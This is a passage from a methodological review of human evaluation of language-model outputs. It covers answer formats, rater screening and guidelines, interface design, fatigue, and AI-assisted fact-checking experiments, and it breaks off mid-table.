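GPT-4 ranked first overall and Mistral last in all four formats. Llama came second in three of them, but Luminous came second when people compared every pair.

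The cost estimates depend on effect sizes from five people per format, so the 32 and the 382 could both be far off. The times aren't quite comparable either, because people using best-worst scaling judged only two broad qualities, honesty and comprehensibility, while the others judged ten. Even so, best-worst scaling took longer than the ratings. Popp and colleagues also didn't test whether people would give the same answers again.

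Three of the five participants who compared every pair found it tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim. Two of the five who answered yes or no wanted a "partly" option. Across all formats, 45% had trouble judging whether a text was "honest", partly because they thought this depended on what the writer intended, and no answer format would fix that problem with the question.

### Why overall preference is a poor substitute

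Overall quality scores under-represent factual errors, so existing preference data, though plentiful, may not show whether outputs are faithful. Hosking and Blunsom had one group of crowdworkers check 900 outputs for ten kinds of error and another group score the outputs' quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer had the strongest effect on the score. Factual errors had much less effect, as did misrepresenting the request's content, which is close to unfaithfulness.

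In a second experiment, they secretly instructed models to sound either authoritative or unsure. Overall quality scores rose with perceived assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this correlation alone doesn't prove bias. The researchers therefore labelled 300 examples themselves. Compared with those labels, crowdworkers missed factual errors and misrepresentations more often when the output was assertive. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in the hesitant outputs than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

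Elangovan and colleagues connect such mistakes to the halo effect, in which a general impression influences judgements of specific qualities. People tend to believe text that is easy to read, and language models write very readable text. Hosking and Blunsom found a similar effect when they showed raters an answer to the wrong prompt. The raters marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although an irrelevant answer can be true.

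Later studies have looked at citations, which can also make an answer seem trustworthy. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed over 12,000 votes between answers from AI search tools. For a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win (coefficient 0.285), but so did answers with more irrelevant citations, to almost the same degree (0.273). These are correlations, so something else about the answers may have attracted the votes, but there is little sign that users were checking the sources.

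Expert raters may be more careful. On SciArena, where 102 trained researchers cast the initial votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155 and irrelevant or contradicting ones had −0.154. But even these raters' preferences are hard to infer afterwards. SciArena's analysis found a slight preference for answers with more citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the site's comparisons, adjusting for factors such as the variety of sources, and found a preference for fewer citations.

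The same problem arises with constraints. If a user sets a limit of 100 words, a rater may still prefer a 130-word answer to a 95-word one because it explains more. That preference would be reasonable, but treating it as a judgment of which answer followed the constraint would give the wrong result.

### Choosing a format

Yes-or-no labels are usually the right format for judging a stated constraint, and for judging faithfulness when the goal is to measure how often a model makes things up. Elangovan and colleagues recommend asking about one fact at a time to limit the halo effect. They found that 9 of 19 papers sampled from leading medical journals instead used Likert scales to judge whether outputs were correct and complete.

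Having raters mark error spans is worth the extra work if someone will use the spans to correct outputs or train an error detector. If researchers only want to know which sentences are bad, sentence labels are easier to collect and compare.

A comparison makes sense when two models are so similar that most of their outputs would get the same score. The question should name the quality being compared, as in "which summary is more faithful?", and raters should be able to answer that the two are equal. Adding a yes-or-no question about each summary would show whether the winner is good enough to use.

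Scores suit qualities that come in degrees, such as how easily a ten-year-old could follow the Apollo summary. Researchers should describe each point on the scale in terms that raters can check. For example, a 5 could mean that the child would understand every word, and a 3 could mean that an adult would have to explain one or two.

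## Who should rate, and how should they be instructed?

Two people can give different answers to the same yes-or-no question because they understood it differently or because nobody told them how to handle doubtful cases. Researchers can reduce both problems through the people they hire and the guidelines they write. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT is a useful first example because Ouyang and colleagues described their raters and instructions in unusual detail.

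### How OpenAI chose its raters

OpenAI hired its roughly 40 raters through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. Candidates took a screening test with four parts:

- They flagged sensitive content, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- They ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers again compared answers.
- They wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
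- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written responses. The last part of the test has no right answers, so they made the final choice subjectively.

No part of OpenAI's screening test focused on whether candidates could spot an unsupported claim or a broken constraint. The test also doesn't seem to have made raters more consistent. Unscreened raters whom OpenAI hired from the same suppliers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. The two groups may have judged different outputs, so this doesn't show that screening lowered agreement.

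Raters scored each output, answered 11 yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked all the outputs for that prompt, with ties allowed. A single question covered all the constraints in the instruction, however many there were. Another covered hallucination, and a third covered whether the output failed to follow the correct instruction. The other eight covered matters such as violent content and harmful advice.

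An earlier form asked whether an output was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped this question because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the output. It instead asked about things raters could see in the text, such as sexual or violent content.

### How an order of priorities settles borderline cases

OpenAI revised its instructions throughout the project, sometimes because raters had found them confusing or inconsistent. For example, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they compared outputs to produce training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

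Under the final instructions, raters could rank a less truthful output higher only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not for a high-stakes task such as medical or legal advice. Suppose one summary of the Apollo passage includes the clause about Michael Collins, which the passage doesn't support, and another leaves it out and is a little dull. A rater who finds the Collins version more helpful would choose it under the training instructions. Under the final instructions, the same rater would choose the dull version, since one extra clause hardly makes a summary *much* more helpful.

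If the dull version were so garbled that a child couldn't follow it, the Collins version would meet all three conditions and win. But if the source were a leaflet about a medicine, and the clearer summary added a dose missing from the leaflet, the garbled summary would win because the stakes are high.

When two outputs were about equally helpful but went wrong in different ways, OpenAI required raters to rank the one more likely to harm the user lower, or to call it a tie if they couldn't tell. For cases still in doubt, it suggested that raters ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

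Raters can still disagree about what counts as "much" or "slightly", but they know what they are disagreeing about. The order of priorities applies only to the overall ranking, so a rater who prefers the Collins version should still report the hallucination in the separate question. The change also means that OpenAI's training comparisons and final evaluations record different preferences, and pooling them would mix two definitions of quality.

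All 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear. Yet the screened raters disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of their comparisons, possibly because people can find the same instruction clear and still read it differently.

### What belongs in a guideline

Suppose a researcher tells raters only to "check that the summary is accurate". They don't know whether to compare it with the passage or with the facts, or how to treat a claim that the passage doesn't mention. Here is a fuller version for raters who judge one claim at a time:

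| Part of the guideline | What raters would read |
|---|---|
| Definition | A claim is supported if the passage states it, or if it must be true given what the passage states. |
| Procedure | Read the whole passage first. For each claim, find the words that settle it, then answer "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell". |
| Worked examples | "They landed on July 20" is supported, because July 16 plus four days is July 20. "Both men were 39" is not supported, because Armstrong was 38. |
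| Borderline rulings | Accept paraphrases and simple arithmetic. Reject a claim that is stronger than the passage, such as "all" where the passage has "almost all". |
| Outside knowledge | Use it to understand words such as "orbit", but never to confirm a fact. "Collins stayed in orbit" is not supported, even if you know it is true. |
| "Cannot tell" | Use this only if you can't work out what the claim means or can't read the passage. If the passage doesn't mention something, answer "not supported". |

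The ruling on "cannot tell" is easy to forget. Without it, some raters would choose that answer for the Collins claim because the passage neither confirms nor denies it. If the researchers then excluded those answers, they would lose many of the extrinsic hallucinations they were trying to count.

### How much do detailed rules help?

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested this with photographs. They asked 307 people to decide whether each of 100 building entrances was barrier-free for wheelchair users, and randomly gave them one of three sets of instructions:

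| Instructions | Content | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | A wheelchair user must be able to enter without another person's help | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | No steps, except a small doorstep if technically necessary; ramps must be safe and easy to use | 76.8% |
| Full rules | No steps, except a doorstep of up to 2 cm; ramps must be safe and easy to use and have a handrail | 85.6% |

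The incomplete rules helped very little. Most of the improvement came with the specific rulings about doorsteps and handrails, which included a tip for judging the height by eye. People with the full rules took about 15% longer per photograph than people with the general standard.

However, one of the researchers had set the correct answers using the full rules. Someone with only the general standard might reasonably accept a ramp without a handrail, and would lose a point for breaking a rule they had never seen. The experiment shows that detailed rules help raters apply the researchers' definition, but not that the definition is a good one. The improvement might also differ for text, which takes longer to judge than a photograph.

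Researchers can't write a rule for every case. Laux and colleagues take their distinction between rules and standards from legal theory, where rules are worth writing if cases are frequent and similar, and a general standard works better if they are rare and varied. A guideline can combine the two by ruling on recurring problems and giving a principle for the rest, as OpenAI did with its question about the customer assistant.

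### Common flaws in guidelines

Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, collected 227 guidelines from papers at three major conferences between 2020 and 2022. Trained students found at least one flaw in 77% of them. The most common flaws were ambiguous task descriptions and unexplained criteria or scale points.

To illustrate the flaws, Ruan and colleagues wrote a faulty guideline for ranking summaries of film reviews, then corrected it. The faulty version shows raters the human-written summary first and labels it as human-written, which may lead them to expect it to be better. The corrected version shows all the summaries in random order. The faulty version also has no rule for two equally good summaries, so the corrected one lets raters give them the same rank.

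One flaw comes from too much instruction. The faulty guideline requires raters to score each sentence on every quality and add up the results, even for coherence, which depends on how the sentences fit together. In the corrected version, raters judge the summary as a whole.

The 77% figure reflects a strict standard. In an example prepared for testing language models, Ruan and colleagues call an instruction ambiguous because raters must judge whether a summary faithfully represents "the source", which they think could mean the input document or common sense. Most raters would probably assume it meant the document. The students also judged only the guidelines, so the study doesn't show how many labels the flaws made wrong.

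Ruan and colleagues found fewer flaws in guidelines written by GPT-3.5, but more than half of those guidelines still had flaws. They recommend having a language model write a first draft, then revising it. This can help with omissions such as a missing rule for ties, but the researchers still have to decide whether the Collins clause should pass.

### Crowdworkers, trained raters and experts

Of the 64 hallucination evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed, 15 used students as raters, 14 used crowdworkers and 12 used experts. Crowdworkers are quick to hire, but finding good ones takes work. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) tried to find reliable raters of summaries on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They admitted only US workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

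Two hundred of these workers began the qualification task. They read definitions of six qualities, including faithfulness, with good and bad examples, and summarized the instructions in their own words. Then they judged three summaries, and the researchers compared the workers' answers with their own. Sixty-two workers failed an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Only 26 of the others scored well enough to continue to a longer set of tasks, which took about an hour, and 12 of them completed it.

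The screening greatly improved agreement. The researchers asked the qualified workers and 276 unscreened workers to judge how much information the two summaries in each pair shared. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.534 for the eight qualified workers who finished and 0.080 for the unscreened workers.

But Zhang and colleagues couldn't show that the qualified workers were right. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between the workers' answers and those of experts was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the workers were good or bad at the task. GPT-4's correlation with the experts was 0.83, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96. Raters can therefore agree fairly well with each other without anyone knowing whether they understand the task as the experts do.

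Recruitment cost $514 in total, or about $43 per qualified worker, but the qualification task paid $2 an hour by the researchers' own figures. Paying a decent wage to everyone who took the test, including the 174 who failed it, would have cost several times as much.

Experts aren't always more consistent. When three researchers did the longer set of tasks, their best pair reached a Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for the best pair of crowdworkers. This comparison favors the crowdworkers, because the best of the 66 pairs formed by 12 people is more likely to be high by luck than the best of the three pairs formed by three. The task was also very subjective, since raters scored from 1 to 10 how well each summary captured the most important information. Subbiah and colleagues' work on short stories gives better evidence about faithfulness, and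 in that study the researchers and the freelancers each missed errors that the other group caught.

Good instructions may matter more than a rater's general education or labeling experience. In Laux and colleagues' analysis, giving people the full rules improved accuracy about three times as much as having a university degree, and about six times as much as having previous labeling experience. People weren't randomly assigned degrees or experience, so these comparisons are rough.

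Raters need subject knowledge to understand some sources, such as medical records, and no guideline can replace it. Sixteen of the evaluations in Schmidtová and colleagues' survey required subject expertise, while 19 didn't mention any required skills.

Even an expert may not know what the person who wrote a prompt meant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had to infer this from the text and may have got it wrong. They told raters to skip prompts where the task was very unclear.

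### Raters who use chatbots

A rater can now paste an item into a chatbot and copy its answer. The best recent evidence concerns written answers, not ratings. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 reported seeing some that came from a language model. Their most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. The paper also cites research in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, admitted using language models for open-ended questions.

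These figures don't show how many raters use chatbots. Researchers who had experienced the problem may have been more likely to answer the survey, while others may have failed to notice it. Nine respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

Chatbot use is probably harder to detect in ratings than in written answers, because a "yes" has no writing style. Attention checks may not help much, since a chatbot given the whole item can follow a highlighted instruction to select a particular answer at least as well as a careful person. Most of the 44 researchers had expected workers to use language models, and about three-quarters of those had taken precautions, most often warnings and attention checks. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that a warning might even give workers the idea of using one.

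The problem is most serious when researchers use human labels to test LLM judges. If some of the "human" labels came from a chatbot, the test partly measures how often two language models agree, and the judge will probably look more accurate than it is. Researchers can ask raters to quote the words in the source that justify each answer. A reviewer can then check whether the evidence is real, although raters could still use a chatbot. A small team whose members talk to the researchers regularly, as OpenAI's did, may also be easier to trust than an anonymous crowd.

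### Checking the work

Only 22 of the 64 evaluations in Schmidtová and colleagues' survey reported how the researchers had checked quality, and only five reported more than one method. The most common method was a pilot, a small trial before the main study. Researchers can use it to find gaps in the guideline while they are still easy to fix. If half the raters in a pilot pass the Collins claim, the rule about outside knowledge needs rewriting.

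Before raters start, a qualification test can show whether they can apply the guideline, and feedback can correct them later. Ruan and colleagues required the students who looked for flaws in guidelines to pass a test on 10 examples. They then reviewed each day's work and made a student redo the batch if accuracy was below 80%. This probably prevented many mistakes, but it also pushed the students towards the researchers' opinions. The students' chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 therefore doesn't come from fully independent judgements.

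Researchers can also hide items with known answers among the ordinary ones. These items should be about as hard as the rest. Ruan and colleagues reproduce one guideline in which raters read that every task would include a text containing random words, and that they should give it 10 to 20 points out of 100. This check catches raters who haven't read the instructions, but not those who read them and judge badly. An Apollo summary that wrongly puts the landing two days after the launch would be a better test. The known answers also have to be right, or careful raters will fail the check.

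Attention checks can remove a lot of noise. When Zhang and colleagues excluded workers who failed the checks, average agreement on the qualification task rose from 0.25 to 0.41. But workers who pass may still put in little effort later. One qualified worker later submitted most of the longer tasks in less time than people usually need to read the articles. Removing that worker's answers raised agreement from 0.40 to 0.45.

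Higher pay can help if raters know what to look for. Laux and colleagues offered some people a £3 bonus for getting at least eight of 10 randomly chosen answers right. These people spent 27% longer on each photograph, but overall accuracy rose only from 78.2% to 80.1%. The improvement was statistically significant only among people with the full rules, whose accuracy reached 86.7% with the bonus.

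### What papers leave out

Readers often can't tell whether researchers took any of these steps. Schmidtová and colleagues looked for 10 details in each evaluation:

- the definition of hallucination and the answer format
- the guidelines and the screen
- the number of raters, who they were, their skills and their pay
- the quality checks and the agreement between raters

Only eight of the 64 evaluations included all 10 items, and 14 included fewer than half. Thirty-seven omitted pay, and some of the others described it only vaguely, for example as "above the minimum wage". Although 46 evaluations provided some form of guidelines, only six gave examples, which are often the quickest way to show raters where a boundary lies.

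Agreement figures were missing from 27 evaluations. One of these used a single rater per item, so it had no agreement to report, and seven others didn't give the number of raters. Where agreement was reported, the survey classed it as high in 20 evaluations, medium in 15 and low in two. The survey suggests that researchers with poor agreement tend to leave it out, perhaps because they expect reviewers to reject the paper. If so, published figures make the task look easier than it is.

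Several conferences use a checklist that asks authors for the full instructions and for details of recruitment and pay, but papers still leave some of this out. Of 47 evaluations subject to the checklist, 14 lacked guidelines and 31 lacked information about pay. In general text-generation research, Ruan and colleagues estimate that only 30% of papers with human evaluations released their guidelines. They searched for words such as "guideline" and "screenshot", so they may have missed some papers that did.

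The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a standard form for recording these details. The first version, *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), has five sections and includes questions about how researchers selected the outputs, who the raters were, what training they received, what they saw and how the researchers processed their answers. Only one of the 64 hallucination evaluations used it.

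One reason may be that the form takes substantial effort to complete, as Shimorina and Belz (2022) acknowledge. The latest version, *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025), improves the questions and guidance and provides a new tool for filling it in. Researchers can also make the form more useful by starting it early. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that they can answer most of the questions before the study begins, when they can still write a missing instruction or add a quality check.

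## How does the screen affect what raters do?

The screen's layout affects how much raters have to remember and which answers take the least effort. Researchers have tested a few layout choices on faithfulness tasks, but much of the other advice comes from surveys or from different kinds of labeling, such as judging whether a tweet is offensive.

### One item, step by step

Pham and colleagues built a three-panel screen for their benchmark of reasoning steps. The left panel shows the numbered source passages and the question, with the correct answer highlighted. The middle panel shows the model's reasoning as numbered steps, and the right panel holds the answer form for one step at a time.

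Suppose a step reads "The Russians won the Battle of Borodino." The rater selects it, looks for the battle in the left panel and finds that the French won. The rater then chooses "unfaithful" on the right, which reveals the error categories, and completes the rest of the form before moving to the next step. A counter shows how many steps the rater has submitted. Raters can also flag a doubtful case for a second opinion or skip a record that makes no sense.

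Finding the right sentence is often the hardest part. The passages for deduction have a median length of 128 words, but those for finding evidence have a median of 1,562. With the longer passages, raters have to scroll or search while remembering what the step means. If the step is beside the source, they can reread it without losing their place. Starting a new item also takes effort, because the rater has to get to know another source.

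Raters who can't find a detail in the source text may decide that it isn't there. In *Real-World Summarization*, 124 crowdworkers marked errors in short summaries of hotel descriptions. Experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no real error in 32. False alarms were more common with longer descriptions, and the researchers suspect that raters marked information they couldn't quickly locate, despite advice to search with Ctrl+F. But carelessness may explain many of these mistakes. The attention checks included a summary that listed views of the Hudson River for a hotel in Dubai, and only 24% of the raters passed the checks.

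### Does highlighting the evidence help?

Krishna and colleagues tested whether highlighting relevant sentences makes raters faster or more accurate, using science fiction stories averaging about 5,200 words. To choose the highlighting software, they marked the best supporting sentences for 125 pieces of summaries by hand and compared eight methods of finding them. The best method, SuperPAL, had the right sentence among its top three suggestions 61% of the time, compared with 47% for the next best. They dropped its weakest suggestions and showed raters at most five.

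They then took 100 pieces of human-written summaries, mostly clauses, and altered 50 of them by changing a name or similar detail or by adding a negation. They also adjusted the surrounding text so that raters couldn't spot an error from a contradiction within the summary. Raters judged whether the story supported each piece. The story had no highlights, SuperPAL's highlights, or highlights on sentences the researchers had chosen by hand, and each rater saw a given summary in only one of these conditions. Agreement in the table is Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for several raters.

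| Highlights | Accuracy | Agreement | Median time per clause | Median time, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 seconds | 115.6 seconds |
| Automatic | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 seconds | 84.6 seconds |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 seconds | 60.4 seconds |

Highlights saved time only at the start. The hand-chosen ones cut the time for the first five clauses by almost half, but raters soon knew the story well enough not to need them. Even the hand-chosen highlights didn't improve accuracy, so the software's mistakes can't fully explain why highlighting didn't make raters more accurate. However, raters who already get 93% right have little room to improve, and a changed name may be easier to catch than the errors models make.

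Krishna and colleagues also questioned five raters who had seen automatic highlights while judging model-written summaries. Four found the highlights sometimes useful, and one found them useful overall. They helped most when a summary was correct and nearly copied the source. Three raters said they couldn't have relied on the highlights without reading the whole source, and the other two said they sometimes could with the stories. One rater tried skimming but found it easier to read everything first.

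All five raters used Ctrl+F, although one used it only for biomedical articles. It worked well for names but less well for emotions and words with synonyms. Unsupported claims took the most searching, because no single sentence can show that a document lacks something. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend telling raters to read the full source and not rely on highlights.

### Why earlier studies favored highlights

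Earlier results on short texts were more encouraging. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, McCann and colleagues had crowdworkers check 100 sentences against news articles. When software highlighted relevant words in the article and possible errors in the sentence, the average time fell from 225 to 178 seconds and agreement between raters (Fleiss' kappa) rose from 0.16 to 0.25. The researchers didn't compare accuracy, so raters may have agreed more only because they followed the same highlights.

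*HighRES* (Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos, 2019) used highlights for a different question, whether a summary contained the important information. Ten people highlighted the important parts of each of 50 BBC articles, and other raters then scored summaries with or without seeing these highlights. The paper measured disagreement as the spread between raters divided by the average score, and this ratio was slightly lower with highlights in four of six comparisons. But highlights also raised the average scores. Multiplying each ratio by its average score gives the spread itself, which was larger with highlights in five of the six comparisons. The lower ratios are therefore weak evidence that highlights made raters more consistent.

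The largest benefit was found in a study of readers, who weren't asked to look for errors. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, showed 20 people medical notes of about 300 words beside AI-written summaries. For half of the questions, hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching part of the note. A language model had chosen these links. When the summaries contained hallucinations, people answered 70% of the questions correctly with links and 12.5% without. When experts had checked the summaries, the figures were 90% and 75%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

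Without the links, many readers probably trusted the summary. Krishna and colleagues' raters already knew they had to check each clause, so highlights helped them less. Short sources may also make it easier to judge whether a highlight is relevant.

### Reviewing and redesigning the screen

In *Lessons from a User Experience Evaluation of NLP Interfaces*, Calò, Penkert and Mahamood (2025) asked three user-experience experts to review four screens from earlier evaluations of generated text. The experts judged each screen against seven design principles, and the researchers converted their answers into scores from 0 (not met) to 2 (met). The best screen averaged 1.19. The worst, at 0.29, was the only one for checking facts. Raters had to compare sentences about baseball games with tables of statistics and count the correct and incorrect facts. The experts objected to the screen's long technical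 instructions, unexplained abbreviations and dense tables. Its answer labels also disappeared once a rater had entered a number.

The ranking is shaky because the experts' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.34, and they criticized the fact-checking screen for lacking a submit button that was missing only because of how Calò and colleagues had hosted the screen. Without the principle this affected, the screen ties for last with another baseball screen. The researchers recommend keeping instructions accessible, marking required questions and showing a progress bar. This advice is sensible, but they didn't test whether it improves labels.

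In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues redesigned a rating screen and tested it on new raters. They started with the five-point form from Popp and colleagues' comparison of four answer formats. All five people who used that form complained about scrolling between the texts and the questions. Across the four formats, most people also struggled to find the instructions and definitions.

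| First version | Redesign |
|---|---|
| Texts scroll out of view | Source and output stay visible, side by side |
| Separate questions with different scale labels | One grid with the same five labels throughout |
| Definitions appear when raters hover over an icon | Definitions unfold when raters click on a quality's name |
| Instructions in the page header | A separate introductory page, with definitions and a sample item |
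| A box for any comments | A box for the reasons behind the ratings |

Five new people used the redesigned screen, and none complained that the texts were hard to see or read. Three opened the definitions without help, but two still had trouble finding them. The share of middle ratings fell from about 15% to 8%, though the new scale labels may explain this. The pages were about half as long, yet rating took about 36 minutes instead of 21, mostly because people wrote more about their decisions.

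Agreement hardly changed. The intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.965 to 0.975. The paper gives both figures the same confidence interval, from −0.18 to 0.26, which must be a mistake because it contains neither figure. The redesign solved some practical problems, but five people per version are too few to show whether the ratings became more accurate.

### Reasons, default answers and multiple questions

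The redesign also gives an idea of how much time written reasons take. They were optional in both versions, but the average person wrote 177 words in the redesign, up from 52. Mertsiotaki and colleagues suggest that the extra time reflects more careful thinking, which general research on decisions associates with greater accuracy. They based this suggestion on the small rise in agreement and did not compare the ratings with correct answers.

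Requiring reasons can also push raters toward one answer. On Pham and colleagues' screen, a rater who chooses "unfaithful" has to pick a category and explain the error, so a tired rater might choose "faithful" because it is quicker. Asking raters who choose "faithful" for the supporting sentence would make the two answers closer in effort.

Calò and colleagues advise against misleading default answers, such as a preset slider. If a slider starts at 50 and a rater leaves it there, nobody can tell whether they meant 50 or skipped the question. Some screens start with a language model's answer selected, as in one condition of *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). For ordinary ratings, it is safer to start with no answer selected and require the rater to choose.

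Small differences in the controls can also affect how much text raters mark. Calò and colleagues cite an experiment in which people marking text selected significantly more words when they could drag across several at once. A model's errors could therefore seem longer just because the marking tool had changed.

Putting several questions on one page saves rereading, but an answer to one question can influence the next. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people checked tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. With the questions on separate screens, people found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. With both questions on one screen, the figure was 41.3%.

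Survey researchers have found that such effects are stronger for opinions than for facts. If this also holds for checklists, the effects should have little influence on counting the hikes in the Ozarks answer and more on judging whether its tone is friendly. Hardy and colleagues collected ratings of fluency and clarity on separate screens for this reason. Separate screens seem worthwhile for broad qualities, but using one for every item on a factual checklist would add a lot of clicking.

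### The order of items and outputs

Earlier items can change a rater's standards. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one rater noticed they tended to give lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. When raters judge faithfulness, a summary with one wrong date could similarly seem acceptable after four that are mostly invented. The evidence is one person's impression of a different task, but it is a good reason to give each rater a different random order. Randomizing doesn't remove the effect, but it stops the same summaries from always benefiting.

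A completely random order would separate summaries of the same source, so raters would have to keep returning to documents they had half forgotten. When Krishna and colleagues collected whole-summary ratings of biomedical articles, they grouped the three summaries of each article and suggested that raters spend the first 15 minutes reading the article. Researchers can keep each source's summaries together and still randomize the order of the sources and the order of the summaries within each source.

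When raters compare two outputs, the side on which each appears seems to matter little. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, repeated 10% of its pairs with the sides swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. In *Polyrating* (2024), a favorable position added about 2.7 rating points with human raters, compared with 37.5 with LLM judges. Length had a much larger effect on people than position did, with longer answers gaining 41 points. These were general comparisons of quality, so position may matter more or less when raters judge constraint-following or faithfulness, but randomizing the sides is easy for any task.

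### Hiding who wrote the text

Raters may judge a text differently depending on who they think wrote it. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people who saw no labels chose AI-written summaries over human-written ones 55% of the time. When the texts were labeled, people tended to prefer the one marked "Human Generated", even if the label was wrong. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports a similar effect for literary passages. Participants chose the AI's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when it was falsely labeled as human.

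Both experiments measured which text people preferred, so the effect on answers to a specific question about faithfulness could be smaller. They also compared human with AI authorship, not one model with another. Still, a rater who has heard that a certain model rarely makes mistakes might check its summaries less carefully, and raters don't need its name to do their job. Researchers should also remove giveaways such as "As ChatGPT, I..." from outputs, provided the edit doesn't change anything the raters are judging.

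Showing raters the correct answer can also influence their judgments. Pham and colleagues' raters could see it while judging each step, which may have made them more lenient towards faulty reasoning that led to it. But seeing the answer may have helped them understand difficult questions, so hiding it could have caused other mistakes.

### Fatigue

Tired raters may start repeating an answer without thinking. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labeled the sentiment of texts in several batches. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. Long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. This is consistent with fatigue, but runs also get longer if one sentiment is more common in later batches.

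A rater's speed is hard to interpret. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers kept one very fast rater's answers because the rater was a professional reader who worked at a steady pace. A steady pace is some evidence against growing fatigue, but someone who skimmed every story could also keep a steady pace.

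A more informative way to measure fatigue is to spread items with known answers throughout the session and compare raters' accuracy at the beginning and end. The early and late items need to be equally difficult, and raters need enough practice beforehand that learning doesn't hide the effects of fatigue.

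## Does help from an AI make raters more accurate?

An AI assistant could save raters a lot of searching by finding evidence or suggesting an answer, but it can also pass on its mistakes. Raters over-rely on an assistant when they follow its wrong advice and so do worse than they would have without it. In the most detailed experiments so far, raters became more accurate when they saw the evidence an AI had found, but not when they also saw its verdict. Even the evidence alone stopped helping once the raters had more practice.

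### The Google DeepMind experiments

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority vote became the reference label. Crowdworkers then judged the same sentences, looking things up online as needed.

The researchers also trained an AI checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, to work in five steps:

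1. Split the sentence into separate claims.
2. Search the web for evidence about each claim.
3. Select word-for-word quotes from the results.
4. Explain whether the quotes support each claim.
5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence.

They ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 30 runs remained and 24 returned "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.8.

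### Sending the hard sentences to people

The checker's verdicts matched 87.7% of the reference labels, and individual raters' answers matched 75.1%. A majority vote among the five or six raters who judged each sentence matched 80.6%, although an appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same vote.

People did better on the sentences where the checker was least sure. On the 280 with a confidence of 0.62 or below, the checker was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used the raters' vote for these 280 sentences and kept the checker's verdict for the other 1,638. The published figures imply that the checker was right on about 92.4% of the sentences it kept, so the combined accuracy was:

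$$\frac{1638 \times 0.924 + 280 \times 0.713}{1918} \approx 89.3\%$$

This is better than either the checker or the raters achieved alone, but more than half of the checker's mistakes never reached a rater. By the same calculation, it made about 125 mistakes on the sentences it kept and about 111 on the 280 that went to people. Even perfect raters would therefore have raised the combined accuracy only to 93.5%.

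The researchers chose the cutoff of 0.62 because it was among the best for these same sentences, so the benefit would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

### Evidence helped, but verdicts misled

Next, Jain and colleagues tested whether AI help could make raters more accurate on the hard sentences. They divided crowdworkers into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and eight saw different parts of the checker's output. The tenth saw two full outputs side by side, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it wasn't. Every assisted group's instructions included a warning that the AI's information could be misleading.

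The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
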